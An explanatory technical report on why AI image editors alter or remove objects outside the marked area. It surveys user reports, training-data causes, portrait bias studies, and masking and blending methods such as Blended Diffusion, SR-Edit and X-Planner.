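For several editors, the background score improved from turn to turn, which would normally mean better preservation. Ye and colleagues hypothesize instead that repeated redrawing makes the measured background changes smaller while the picture continues to move away from the original. This would make sense if the picture had already come to resemble the generator's usual output, since another pass would then have less to change.

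The hypothesis is plausible, but three turns is a short test, and the scores don't compare the textures with those the generator usually produces. In Libman and colleagues' forty-turn test, an automatic picture-quality score fell even when the latents skipped the autoencoder between turns. This complicates the hypothesis, because FLUX.2 was by then drifting towards pictures worse than those it normally draws.

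### What ChatGPT users reported in 2026

In several threads on OpenAI's forum, users report that the whole picture changed when they asked for a small edit. The threads include some useful measurements and some guesses about how ChatGPT works internally.

The most detailed account is *Observed mismatch between ChatGPT image-editing UI and full-frame regeneration behavior*. The user's original was a 2048×2048 PNG (5.58 MB), but the copy available to the assistant in the chat was a 1536×1536 JPEG (about 0.42 MB), with 44% fewer pixels. The user found DALL-E labels in the metadata of all 16 returned pictures they checked. Some also carried the label "inpainting", the usual term for filling in a marked area. When the user asked for changes only to the lower body, the background, hair and face changed too.

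The measurements don't prove the user's conclusion that ChatGPT discards the original and generates a new picture from text, with the smaller copy as a reference. The image model may receive a different copy from the one the assistant can open, and the tool's name, "image_gen.text2im", doesn't show what data it takes in. Changing one pixel is enough to change a file's *hash*, a short code calculated from its contents, so the completely different hash the user cited doesn't show that nothing of the original survived. The altered faces and hair are better evidence of redrawing, because resizing and compression would not turn a face in a new direction. The user gave no figures for the size of the changes.

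In *Possible regression in reference-image-based image edit/regenerate behavior since around Mar 12*, a user reported that ChatGPT cropped the picture in each of more than 20 attempts at small corrections, although the requests forbade it. In four separate tests that generated pictures from text alone, every picture was 1024×1536 or 1536×1024 pixels. The user suspected that ChatGPT was also forcing edits into these two shapes, but said they could not verify the cause.

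If the suspicion is right, some objects could disappear because they were cropped out rather than because the generator failed to draw them. Cropping a landscape photograph from 4:3 to 3:2 at full width removes 11% of its height, along with anything in that strip.

A support reply in the same thread, signed Avinash, said that "image edits may sometimes extend beyond the selected area" and that exact preservation of pixels is not always guaranteed. It advised the user to start from the original picture in a new conversation, select only the area to change, keep the original proportions and make one local edit at a time. Starting from the original makes sense because drift builds up over repeated edits. But making one edit at a time can add drift if each edit starts from the previous result, because five changes then require five redraws.

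The August thread *How to preserve images during edits?* has no measurements, but it describes the problem well. A user wanted to add a cashier to a picture of a cafeteria that they had spent weeks perfecting. Correcting the cashier's pose sometimes changed the architecture, furniture and lighting, and the selection tool did not reliably prevent this. The user suspected that the language model understood the request but passed it to the image model as a request for a new picture. This is possible, since OpenAI's Responses API can generate a new picture when the user wanted an edit, but an ordinary full-frame edit could look much the same. Another user saw entirely new characters instead of edits, but soon afterwards the feature seemed to work again, so a temporary fault may explain some of these reports.

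### What redrawing explains about the missing cup

Full-frame regeneration makes it possible for the cup to disappear, because nothing puts it back if the generator draws bare counter instead.

Redrawing the whole picture doesn't explain why the cup disappears while the tiles and the other objects survive, since the editor redraws all of them. In one PasteBench scene with two parked cars, Libman and colleagues tried a correction that restores only pixels that changed slightly. After 20 turns, the car on the left was missing, although the editor had redrawn both cars at every turn.

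## Why unmarked objects disappear

If the cup vanishes but the tiles survive, the cause must affect the cup in particular. The model may mistake the cup for the object to edit, either because the user's instruction also describes it or because the mark seems to indicate it. The model may have trained on pictures in which unmentioned objects disappeared, or it may replace unusual details with typical ones. A removal tool may also edit a larger area than the user painted. These causes would produce somewhat different results, so the returned picture can help distinguish them.

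### Instructions that fit several objects

Suppose a photograph shows three people, each with a bag, and the user circles one bag and types "remove the bag". Those words could refer to any of the three bags, so a model that relies more on the words than on the circle may remove the wrong one, or all of them.

*UnicEdit-10M* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit, which were used to produce its training examples. For example, the instruction "remove the bag from the person", given for a picture of several people, can leave the picture unchanged or lead to an unexpected edit. *FineEdit* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also argues that text often can't single out one object in a crowded scene. Its examples include failures by Google's Nano Banana Pro, though the researchers chose them to promote their own editor.

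A reasonable interpretation of a broad request can include changes to unmarked objects. *Beyond Simple Edits* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents X-Planner, a model that splits such requests into simple steps. When a user asked for a breakfast theme, X-Planner proposed replacing the pasta with pancakes and the wine glass with a coffee mug. For "make this look like a serene Zen garden", one of its steps was to remove the people. An ordinary editor that interpreted the request the same way would not list its steps, so the user would learn that the people had been removed only by looking at the edited image.

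If unclear targets cause much of the unwanted change, a mask should reduce it. Yeh and colleagues tested UltraEdit, an open editor, on MagicBrush with and without human-drawn masks. Those masks lowered the average pixel error only from 6.1% to 5.8% of the brightness range, while masks from X-Planner lowered it to 5.3%. These averages cover the whole picture, including the requested edit, so they could hide a large benefit in the few pictures with ambiguous instructions.

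When an ambiguous instruction causes an error, the error should be the requested change applied to the wrong object. "Make the vase blue" might turn a second vase blue, or even a cup that looks like a vase, but its ambiguity wouldn't explain why the cup disappeared. Ambiguity is a better explanation when the user asked for a removal. Even then, if the cup disappears just as often after the user rewrites the instruction to fit only one object, the wording was probably not the cause.

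### Marks attached to the wrong object

With an instruction such as "remove this", only the mark identifies the target. A model that links a circle around a vase to the cup beside it will remove the cup. Tests of scribble-guided editors have shown that models misread marks and sometimes apply a request to the wrong mark.

Boxes have similar problems. Xu and colleagues report that Qwen-Image-Edit and LongCat-Image-Edit, another open editor, accept boxes, but the edit often leaks into the surroundings or traces of the box remain in the picture. But a leak across the edge of the box is boundary spill and doesn't show that the model chose the wrong object.

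FineEdit, the editor that Xu and colleagues built, receives the location in a form that needs less interpretation. The software turns the box into a mask $M$, with 0 inside the box and 1 outside, and multiplies the source picture $x_{\text{src}}$ by it, pixel by pixel:

$$x_{\text{msk}} = M \odot x_{\text{src}}$$

The masked picture is the kitchen photograph with a blank square where the vase was. The encoder compresses it into a latent, and the software attaches each cell of that latent to the matching cell of the new picture. This gives the model information about whether each cell is inside or outside the box. A small additional network also feeds information from the masked picture into later layers of the model.

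Xu and colleagues report that, on their own test of 1,000 pictures, FineEdit preserves backgrounds better than Qwen-Image-Edit and LongCat-Image-Edit. But they also changed the training data and how they scored results during training, so the comparison doesn't show how much specifying the location more clearly helped.

If the model had attached the mark to the cup instead of the vase, it would have left the vase unchanged. In the kitchen example the vase turned blue, which counts against this explanation. The explanation would work only if the model attached the mark to both objects, then recoloured the vase and deleted the cup.

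### Training pairs with changes nobody requested

Most instruction-following editors learn from *triples* of a source picture, an instruction and a target picture showing the desired result. The training software adds noise to the target, and the network learns to recover it using the source and the instruction. Training adjusts the network to make its recovery more accurate across the whole picture.

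An unmarked object can disappear when the target contains a change that the instruction leaves out. If the instruction is "make the vase blue" and the target also lacks the cup, the target shows bare counter in the cup's cells. The network therefore gets a better result by predicting bare counter than by reproducing the cup.

More training might not help. Suppose 2% of the training pairs lose an object the instruction doesn't mention, and nothing in the source picture or the instruction predicts which pairs these are. A model that learned the pattern of these pairs perfectly would also lose an object in about 2% of similar edits. Real models learn imperfectly and from mixed data, so the two rates may differ, but training longer on the same pairs would not remove the fault.

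#### From InstructPix2Pix to UnicEdit-10M

InstructPix2Pix, a 2022 project by Tim Brooks, Aleksander Holynski and Alexei Efros, pioneered training on synthetic image pairs and used about 313,000 of them. Stable Diffusion generated both pictures in each pair. A technique called Prompt-to-Prompt helped preserve the structure of the first picture in the second, but it did not guarantee that every cup in the first would appear in the second.

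InstructPix2Pix filtered its training pairs with CLIP, a network that measures how well pictures and text match. CLIP compares whole pictures, so the loss of a small cup could easily have had little effect on the score. Ye and colleagues list the dataset as having no check for failed edits and no later correction of the instructions.

Ye and colleagues built UnicEdit-10M, a set of about 10 million triples, from existing pictures. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and writes text, proposed three to seven instructions for each picture. FLUX.1 Kontext or Qwen-Image-Edit then carried out the instructions to produce the targets. This method makes it practical to produce millions of examples, but both editors redraw the whole frame. If one of them erases the cup and nobody notices, the next editor is trained to repeat that mistake.

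Ye and colleagues therefore check the pairs afterwards. A model describes the source and target images, assesses whether a valid edit took place, and rewrites the instruction to match the visible change. This could make a faulty pair usable. If the new instruction is "make the vase blue and remove the cup", the pair no longer trains the editor to delete things without being asked.

To make the check affordable, Ye and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen-Verify, on examples of successful edits, edits with no visible effect, and edits whose instructions named the right target but described the change wrongly. No category was specifically for edits that succeeded but also removed something else, though Qwen-Verify may still detect a missing cup.

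#### Pairs made without an editing model

Pairs from other sources can have the same problem. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), a family of image and video models, first trained its editor on about 150 million collected pairs, with generated instructions describing how the second picture differs from the first. If an instruction omits a small difference, that difference becomes an unrequested change. For the next stage, the paper describes an automatic filter that examined only the target picture, so it could not detect that a cup on a counter in the source was missing from the target. Human annotators then chose the best examples from about 600,000 candidates, which gave them a chance to catch such losses.

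People also change more than one thing when they edit pictures by hand. *REALEDIT* (2025), which uses edits from Reddit, notes that these edits often rearrange objects or people. It excluded image pairs whose structure had changed too much and found that the filtered data produced a more capable model. However, its evaluation relied partly on VIEScore, and Ye and colleagues criticise part of that score for missing unintended changes in areas the edit should have left alone.

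#### How many pairs are faulty

The published rejection figures suggest that faulty pairs are common, but they don't show how many contain unrequested changes. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling for Instruction-Guided Image Editing* (2025), which describes the editor VAREdit, reports using a vision-language model to screen pairs from SEED-Data-Edit, a large public set. The screening prompt asked whether the difference between the pictures matched the instruction "precisely without additional elements". The screening removed about 1 million pairs, and the remaining collection of 3.92 million also included pairs from a second set, so about a fifth of the total failed. Pairs were also rejected for poor alignment with the instruction, blur and distortion, so the share that failed because of an extra change could be much smaller.

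*VINS-120K* (2026) describes even stricter filtering, which kept only 20% of the pairs. The developers rejected damaged files, poor picture quality and unattractive pictures as well as mismatched instructions, so the 80% rejection rate doesn't measure how many pairs contained unrequested changes. They also warn that vision-language models can be unreliable judges of edits, so some faulty pairs may have passed.

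Xu and colleagues checked their 1.2 million pairs more directly. They compared the changed area with a box around the intended target and discarded pairs whose changes extended too far outside it. They measured the overlap using *intersection over union*, the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together.

This works well for large changes but poorly for something like the cup. Suppose the blue vase fills 24,000 of the 40,000 pixels in the marked square, and nothing else changes. The score is

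$$\frac{24{,}000}{40{,}000} = 0.60$$

If the cup also disappears, its 3,600 pixels enlarge the combined area, and the score becomes

$$\frac{24{,}000}{43{,}600} \approx 0.55$$

A slightly thinner vase would lower the score by the same amount. A threshold strict enough to detect the missing cup would therefore also reject many good edits.

Some developers continue training the editor with an automatic judge that scores its results. Xu and colleagues argue that a single score for the whole picture often misses small changes. They scored the target area and the background separately, using a pixel comparison as part of the background score, and added the two scores. Erasing the cup therefore lowers an editor's score more than it would with a judge that mainly scores the vase.

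A fair test of this explanation would be to train the same editor twice, once on ordinary pairs and once on pairs that are identical outside the target. If both versions erased unmarked objects equally often, faulty pairs would be an unlikely cause. FineEdit doesn't settle the question because it changed the data, scoring and network together.

### Typical details in place of unusual ones

When the original photograph gives only weak guidance, the generator may draw what was most common in its training images. It could turn a handmade cup with a crooked handle into an ordinary white mug, or a small, unclear shape into part of the counter.

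Researchers have proposed this kind of explanation for AI-generated faces. In Nautilus' *Will AI Permanently Change Our Idea of Beauty?*, the neuroscientist Alice Mado Proverbio says that these faces look more average and prototypical than real ones because models combine the features most common in their training pictures. The sociologist AJ Alvero adds that the internet contains an unusually large share of attractive faces, and that human feedback during training may push models further toward them. Both were discussing pictures generated from scratch, whereas an editor also has the original face to copy.

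#### Measurements on edited portraits

*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) tested editors including Step1X-Edit, Qwen-Edit and FLUX.2-dev on portraits of people from different racial groups. Skin became lighter in 62–71% of the edited portraits, depending on the editor. The share was 72–75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people. Edits also changed the apparent race of 14% of the Indian people and 1% of the White people.

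The results fit a tendency to replace less common features with more common ones. Some of the skin lightening could come from an editor brightening every picture, which would lighten everyone's skin but might be easier to detect on darker skin. Brightening alone is a less convincing explanation for the changes in apparent race. The figures come from a deliberately balanced set of portraits, so they don't measure how often these changes happen to ordinary users.

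#### The BBC Wales tests

In October 2026, BBC Wales tested five AI tools with photographs of people who had visible differences and the instruction "make this person normal". According to Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the visible differences from the first photograph but left hair and clothing unchanged, while Claude and Meta AI refused. With a second photograph, ChatGPT and Grok made the change again, but Gemini refused. These eight reported responses are too few to estimate how often any of the tools removes visible differences or refuses.

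According to Tech Times UK, the tests used a photograph and a written request, with no marked area. More importantly, the request was for a "normal" person. The three tools that complied treated scars or skin conditions as abnormal, which is troubling, but they were following a request to change the person's appearance. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether an editor would remove a scar while changing the colour of a shirt.

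Two other cases involved no such request, but their causes are less clear. Tech Times UK also reports on Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare skin condition. A workplace newsletter printed a photograph of her with smoother skin and without the redness and hard skin on her hands. Her workplace had reportedly used AI only to rearrange pictures. Canva, the design company involved, said it does not automatically retouch photographs and was investigating.

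Marie Claire UK's *AI Edited My Face Without Asking* describes what happened when the writer's boyfriend asked an unnamed AI tool to add a dalmatian to a photograph of her. The tool also gave her straight white teeth, higher cheekbones, smoother skin and neater eyebrows. This is closer to the missing cup because the request concerned only the dog, but it is one person's account of one photograph, with no repeated runs.

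#### Hidden changes to the instruction

The typical details may also come from the words that reach the image model. Kehan Sheng of the University of British Columbia and her colleagues studied 4,800 pictures of farms from DALL·E 3, an older OpenAI model. Green pastures appeared in 94% of the dairy farm pictures, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes*. GPT-4 had rewritten the researchers' short requests before DALL·E 3 received them. When the researchers suppressed the rewriting, 60% of the dairy pictures showed cows indoors, and only 4% of the pictures of American dairies showed pasture.

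DALL·E 3 could draw ordinary modern farms, but the rewritten requests seldom described them. An edit could lose objects in a similar way if a language model turned "make the vase blue" into a description of a tidy kitchen with only a blue vase on the counter. This is a guess, since the study covered pictures generated from scratch rather than edits, and a model that ChatGPT no longer uses by default.

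If typical details are replacing unusual ones, strange objects should disappear or change more often than common objects of the same size and contrast. Equal rates would be evidence against this explanation. An ordinary cup disappearing from a kitchen counter gives it little support, because kitchens usually contain cups.

### Removal tools that enlarge the region

If the user paints over only a vase, removing it can leave its shadow behind. To avoid this, a removal tool can enlarge the mask, or look for shadows and attached objects and add them to the mask. A cup that touches the vase or stands in its shadow could then disappear too.

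Some systems enlarge masks on purpose. X-Planner, by Yeh and colleagues, expands them by 20% for edits that change an object's shape and for some replacements. If the 20% applies to width and height, the marked square in the kitchen would grow from 200 to 240 pixels across, extending 20 pixels further on each side. For removals, X-Planner uses the object's original mask.

#### Lightroom Classic 14.5

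In August 2025, users of Adobe's Lightroom Classic 14.5 reported that its Generative Remove feature was changing parts of photographs they had not painted over. A thread on Adobe's forum, *Gen Remove now changes elements outside the painted mask* (2025), includes several direct comparisons between versions.

One user carefully selected the area around some roofs and chimneys in the original poster's sample photograph. Version 14.4 made small changes outside the selection. With the same selection, version 14.5 changed the roofs and chimneys much more noticeably. The original poster found a similar difference on a car's bumper. Another user painted a circle over a spot, with "Use generative AI" on and "Detect objects" off, and saw the grain change well outside the circle.

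The original poster said the fault affected every picture, and others described distorted eyes after selecting only nearby skin. One person reported the same problem in Lightroom's mobile app. The user who had reproduced the fault on the roofs did not notice it in their own removals, which were usually simpler. The fault was real, but it seems to have been more visible in some pictures than in others.

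Adobe said on August 19 that it was looking into the reports. In the meantime, the original poster returned to version 14.3.1. On December 15, Adobe announced that its December release contained an update for the problem and marked it as fixed.

The comparisons are good evidence that version 14.5 changed more of the surrounding picture. Generated results vary from run to run, but chance probably doesn't explain why several users found the same difference on different photographs. The comparisons don't show that Adobe had enlarged the region to clear shadows. The circle over the spot is evidence against this, since a small spot in the grain probably has no shadow or attached object to remove. Adobe gave no technical cause in its replies.

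#### Photoshop 26.11 and 27.0

The Photoshop reports describe larger changes but include weaker tests. *Remove Tool bug removing outside brushed area* (arzelia, October 2025) reports that the Remove tool in version 26.11 on a Mac often filled almost the whole image, leaving much of it blurry. At other times it painted a soft black patch. Generative AI was on, the tool was set to "More Stable" and to sample all layers, and "remove after each stroke" was off.

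A second user with the same version on a Mac also saw the tool fill the whole canvas, but only at random. They suggested using a smaller brush or turning generative AI off. One Adobe community manager replied that the behaviour "could be expected" from the limited description and asked for a video and system information. He also suggested turning off a graphics setting and trying the beta version. Another manager repeated the request for a video, but the thread contains no diagnosis or fix.

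A month later, *Removal tool fills whole blank part of image* (ponderWoods, 2025) described a similar fault in Photoshop 27.0.0 on Windows 11. The picture covered only part of the canvas, but the tool filled the whole canvas. Removing one antenna from a butterfly produced a page full of butterflies. The user called the fault "very repeatable" and tried again after restarting the computer. A community expert found that the tool worked as expected in version 27.0 on another system. Adobe did not reply in the thread.

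A shadow or attached object doesn't explain a page full of butterflies. It seems more likely that Photoshop mishandled the mask or the blank canvas, although neither thread establishes this. A tool that enlarges the marked region to clear shadows should make extra changes only on or near those shadows, so changes across the whole canvas, or around a spot with no shadow, count against that explanation.

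### Which causes have experimental support

None of these studies made an unmarked object disappear by changing only one thing. Experiments show that models misread marks, that portrait editors change skin tone and apparent race unevenly, and that hidden rewriting can fill a new picture with typical scenes. The Lightroom comparisons show that a software update can increase changes outside a selection. Clearing shadows is only a plausible reason for those changes, and the evidence from the spot makes it less plausible.

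Ambiguous instructions clearly cause some failed edits, but the studies don't show how often they cause an editor to remove an unmarked object. The evidence that faulty training pairs make objects disappear is also indirect. Developers find and discard many bad pairs, and the training method would teach an editor to copy any unrequested changes in the pairs that remain. But nobody in these studies measured whether cleaner pairs led to fewer missing objects.

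Faulty training pairs are the most plausible of the five explanations for the cup disappearing from the kitchen. The vase turned blue, so the model found the right target. The user didn't use a removal tool, and cups are common on kitchen counters.

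## Enforcing the region while the picture is generated

If the model starts to draw bare counter where the cup stood, the software running it can still put the cup back before the last step, for example by overwriting the latent outside the marked area at every denoising step. Some developers instead train the model to leave that area unchanged. Several recent methods estimate which area to protect when the user has marked nothing or only a rough patch. Most of these methods change the model's calculation, so someone who only sends pictures to a closed service can't add them.

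### Blending at every step

In step-by-step blending, the generator carries out a denoising step, and the software then combines its result with the original picture:

$$z = m \odot z_{\text{edit}} + (1-m) \odot z_{\text{source}}$$

The mask $m$ is 1 in the cells to edit and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. The term $z_{\text{edit}}$ is the generator's latest result, and $z_{\text{source}}$ is the latent of the original photograph, with noise added to match the amount left in the new picture at that step. The noise is necessary because the generator is designed for a grid that is equally noisy throughout.

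Suppose the kitchen's latent had only four cells in a row, and at the current noise level each cell held 0.8 times its picture value plus 0.6 times its noise value.

| | Counter | Vase | Vase | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Original latent | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.50 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Original with noise | 0.70 | −1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Generator's result | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
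| After blending | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The software replaced the generator's 0.10 in the cup's cell with 0.50. The next step starts from the blended row, so the generator continues drawing the vase beside a half-formed cup. After the last step no noise remains, and the cup's cell ends at exactly 1.00, whatever the generator drew there.

Blending once at the end would protect that cell equally well, but the generator would have drawn the vase to fit its own version of the counter, so the vase might not match the original counter. *Blended Latent Diffusion under Attention Control for Real-World Video Editing* (2024) explains that each blend can leave the edited and preserved parts inconsistent and that the next denoising step can repair this.

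Omri Avrahami, Dani Lischinski and Ohad Fried published the method in 2022 as Blended Diffusion. RePaint (2022) used almost the same formula to fill holes in pictures without a text instruction, though its mask is reversed, with 1 marking the area to keep. RePaint also repeats each step several times, adding a little noise back after a blend and denoising again, which gives the generator more chances to match the new part to the old. Both methods blended pixels, while Blended Latent Diffusion, also by Avrahami and colleagues, moved the blending into the latent so that it would work with models such as Stable Diffusion.

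Later versions changed the mask. Differential Diffusion, described in *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), lets the user set how strongly each place may change, not just whether it may change. *ReFlex* (2025) finds the mask from a word. If the user describes the original as "photo of a red car" and the result as "photo of a blue car", it locates the cells that respond to "car" and blends everything else during the early steps. This requires a description of the original.

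Blending is not standard in instruction-following editors, and Qwen-Image-Edit and Step1X-Edit work without it. He and colleagues added it to both using the simpler noise rule that such models follow, $z_{\text{source}} = \sigma\epsilon + (1-\sigma)z_0$, where $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0 as the picture forms. At $\sigma = 0.4$, the cup's cell in the example would hold 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 1.00 = 0.40. KV-Edit, a 2025 method for the same family of models, achieves a similar effect by updating only the cells inside the user's mask.

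### Why a latent mask does not fix the pixels

A hard mask in the latent does not give a hard boundary in the picture. The software first has to shrink the mask to the latent grid, which moves its edges much as rounding to 16×16 blocks does. With Stable Diffusion's 8×8-pixel cells, the edges of the marked square in the kitchen fall in the middle of cells. If every cell that the square touches counts as marked, a strip 4 pixels wide outside each side of the square is left unprotected. If only cells entirely inside the square count, the outermost 4 pixels of the square stay locked, and part of the vase's rim could keep its old colour.

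The decoder causes a second problem because it uses neighbouring cells to calculate a pixel. Take an invented decoder that computes the cup's brightness as 0.9 times its own cell plus 0.1 times the vase cell next to it. For the original latent, the result is

$$0.9 \times 1.00 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.925$$

If the blue vase changes its cell from 0.25 to 0.65, the cup's brightness becomes 0.965, although the cup's own cell hasn't changed. The original photograph might have had a brightness of 0.95 at that point, in which case the decoder would have got the cup slightly wrong even without an edit.

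Real decoders combine cells in more complicated ways. For this reason, *SR-Edit* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that differences between latents don't reliably indicate differences between pixels.

These errors are usually small. *CannyEdit* reproduces background scores on PIE-Bench, a set of pictures with human-drawn edit masks. Encoding and decoding alone gave a typical error of about 2.0% of the brightness range, and KV-Edit gave 2.2%. Keeping the outside cells intact therefore removed nearly all the error that the autoencoder did not cause. Prompt-to-Prompt, which had no mask to enforce, gave about 15%. Blending through the last step should keep the cup from being erased if the mask is right, but it still leaves a faint redraw.

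Avrahami and colleagues noticed the problem in Blended Latent Diffusion. According to *High-Resolution Image Editing via Multi-Stage Blended Diffusion* (2022), the losses in the autoencoder made the edit blend poorly with the original. They briefly retrained the decoder for each edited picture, training it to match the photograph outside the marked area and its own first output inside. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) says this guarantees that the background returns, which is too strong. The retrained decoder still calculates every pixel, so it can come very close to the photograph without matching it exactly, whereas pasting the original pixels back would give an exact match.

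### Models trained to fill a masked area

An inpainting model learns to fill in a hidden part of a picture. During training, the network receives a noisy latent of the whole picture, a latent of the picture with that part hidden, and the mask, and it has to recover the complete picture. Stable Diffusion Inpainting and FLUX.1-Fill work this way.

Training of this kind encourages preservation because the picture outside the hole is the same in the input and the target of every training example. Reproducing it is the easiest way for the network to lower its error. But the finished model still calculates the outside cells instead of copying them, so it can greatly reduce its average error and still occasionally get a cup handle wrong. FLUX.1-Fill preserved the background well on PIE-Bench, with a typical error of about 2.9%, compared with 2.0% for encoding and decoding alone.

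Because the hole leaves a blank patch where the vase stood, the model may draw a blue vase of a different shape.

In *RAA*, Liu, Hou and colleagues compared editors on the additions and removals in MagicBrush. They measured the average pixel difference from the correct result over the whole picture, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each edit was successful and natural.

| Editor | Region given | Average pixel difference | Successful edits |
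|---|---|---|---|
| UltraEdit | None | 5.6% | 34.1% |
| UltraEdit | Mask | 3.5% | 42.3% |
| FLUX.1-Fill | Mask | 4.2% | 49.8% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | None | 4.5% | 68.2% |
| RAA | None | 4.9% | 70.1% |
| RAA | Box | 4.1% | 79.4% |

A mask helped UltraEdit much more here than in the tests by Yeh and colleagues, where human-drawn masks lowered its average error on MagicBrush only slightly. This may be because Liu and colleagues kept only additions and removals, for which the location of the edit may matter more. The two editors with masks made fewer successful edits than Kontext or RAA, which Liu and colleagues attribute to artefacts and inconsistencies in the results.

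RAA also shows why the type of model is not enough to tell what it protects. It is built on FLUX.1-Fill, but it places the original and new pictures side by side and hides the entire new one. The user's box goes into the mask input as a highlight and does not limit what the model repaints, so RAA redraws the cup even when the box surrounds only the vase.

### Estimating the region

Many users type a request without marking anything, and others mark the area only roughly. The software then has to find the region to edit before it can protect the rest of the picture.

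#### Task-Aware Localization

In April 2026, He and colleagues proposed Task-Aware Localization, which adds a region to Qwen-Image-Edit or Step1X-Edit without further training:

1. The software reads the editor's *attention*, the numbers that determine how much each part of the input influences another. It marks the cells most closely connected with the relevant words in the instruction, such as "vase", once in the original picture and once in the new one.
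2. It averages the internal features of the marked cells and of the unmarked cells. It then assigns every cell to the average that it resembles more, which fills in parts of the object that the attention missed.
3. It chooses a region to suit the task. The region for a removal or a change of colour comes from the original picture, and the region for an addition comes from the new one. A replacement uses both.
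4. It keeps the largest connected piece, fills small holes and expands the result.
5. At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 28, it blends a noised copy of the original into everything outside the region.

The instruction "make the vase blue" refers to the vase, so the cup should be in the protected area. But the generator can change that area again during the last 13 steps. The cup will probably remain because the generator sets the broad layout early, but its fine detail can still change.

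The test results are consistent with this. For edits that added something to the picture, a single blend at step 5 raised the score for preserving the rest of the picture from 89.5 to 93.6 out of 100, and blending at all three steps raised it to 94.5. A fourth blend at step 20 lowered the score slightly to 94.1 and made the pictures look less natural. He and colleagues think the frozen surroundings no longer fit the new content by step 20.

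The paper reports that the method preserves more of the picture without weakening the edits. This is true on average, but for replacements the instruction-following score fell from 87.0 to 85.2.

#### SR-Edit

SR-Edit finds the region from the picture that the editor is about to produce:

1. After the first 30% of the steps, the software runs ahead in larger steps to get a draft of the edited picture.
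2. It compares the draft with the original pixel by pixel and chooses the threshold that best separates small differences from large ones.
3. It removes specks, closes gaps and discards changed patches of fewer than 1,000 pixels. What remains is the edit region, $M$.
4. During the next few steps, it pulls the rest of the picture towards the original.
5. It makes a new draft, estimates the region again and repeats the correction.

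The pull depends on the difference between the original, $x_{\text{source}}$, and the finished picture that the generator currently predicts, $\hat{x}_0$:

$$-\lambda(t)\,(1-M)\odot(\hat{x}_0 - x_{\text{source}})$$

If the generator predicts 0.20 for the cup's cell and the original value is 1.00, the correction is $0.8\,\lambda(t)$, which raises the cell's value. The strength $\lambda(t)$ grows over the correction steps. Unlike blending, this doesn't put the original value back, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may preserve slightly less than a hard replacement would.

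The method assumes that intended changes are large and connected, while accidental ones are faint and scattered. Wang and colleagues checked this with an editor's results on MagicBrush, using the pixels that accounted for half of the total change. These pixels formed 1,472 separate patches outside the human-drawn regions and 100 inside them.

That describes a faint redraw well, but a missing cup is also a large, connected change. If the 60×60-pixel cup has already vanished from the draft, the changed patch covers 3,600 pixels, well above the 1,000-pixel limit. SR-Edit could then treat the bare counter as part of the edit and leave it alone. If a 30×30-pixel object were missing, SR-Edit would dismiss the change as a speck and try to restore the object. This follows from the method's steps, but Wang and colleagues' scores would not reveal it because they are averages.

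SR-Edit also takes longer. The average time for an edit with Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 rose from 54 to 75 seconds.

#### X-Planner

X-Planner, the model by Yeh and colleagues that splits broad requests into simple steps, also draws a mask for each step. They built it on GLaMM, a model that outlines objects named in a text, and trained it on 260,000 examples of complex requests with their simpler steps. For each step, X-Planner labels the type of edit, then names and outlines the object to change. When the step adds an object, there is nothing to outline yet, so X-Planner predicts a box where the object could go. An editor such as UltraEdit then receives the simple instruction and the region.

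On PIE-Bench, 79% of the area in X-Planner's masks was correct, and the masks covered 81% of the area they should have. At those averages, a mask for the 40,000-pixel square in the kitchen would include 32,400 of the right pixels and about 8,600 wrong ones. The wrong pixels would cover more than twice the area of the cup. They might all lie along the edge of the vase, or some might fall on the cup.

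Yeh and colleagues also tried a check after every step. A vision-language model scored how well the picture matched the instruction, from 0 to 4, and the editor tried again with a new seed if the score was too low. Allowing up to four retries raised the final score for following instructions from 70.6 to 73.1 out of 100. Because the check scores only the match to the instruction, a picture with a blue vase could pass even if the cup had disappeared.

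#### CannyEdit

CannyEdit works with FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model. The user marks the area to edit with a mask, a rough oval, or a single point. The software first runs the generation process backwards to find noise that leads to the original photograph, while recording guidance from a small additional network that follows the edges in the picture. It then generates the new picture from that noise and applies the recorded guidance only outside the marked area. One prompt describes the object to draw inside the marked area, and another describes the whole scene.

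If the mask is rough, a segmentation model outlines the new object partway through generation, and this outline replaces the user's mask. In a test with red ovals, the overlap between the new object and the oval, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.89 for CannyEdit, 0.68 for FLUX.1 Kontext and 0.34 for Qwen-Image-Edit.

The edges should help keep the cup in place because it has a clear outline, but they carry much less information about its colour. CannyEdit's typical background error on PIE-Bench was about 3.1%, slightly more than FLUX.1-Fill's.

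Looser control can make the edit look better. *CannyEdit* includes a study in which 96 ordinary users saw a real photograph beside an edited one and tried to identify the edited one. They identified KV-Edit's pictures 87% of the time and CannyEdit's 49% of the time, which is about chance. The study used only successful edits, so it compares how natural they looked, not how often each method worked.

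#### Scores for the four methods

The table gives scores without and with each method. CannyEdit has only one score because it is a complete editor.

| Method | Editor | Test | Preservation | Edit success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-Aware Localization | Qwen-Image-Edit | EdiVal-Bench, 572 pictures | 90.1 → 94.4 | 70.8 → 71.2 |
| Task-Aware Localization | Step1X-Edit | EdiVal-Bench, 572 pictures | 94.0 → 94.8 | 59.1 → 60.8 |
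| SR-Edit | Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | PIE-Bench, 578 edits | Error 9.4% → 8.5% | 27.0 → 26.9 |
| SR-Edit | InstructPix2Pix | PIE-Bench, 578 edits | Error 15.0% → 13.5% | 25.9 → 26.0 |
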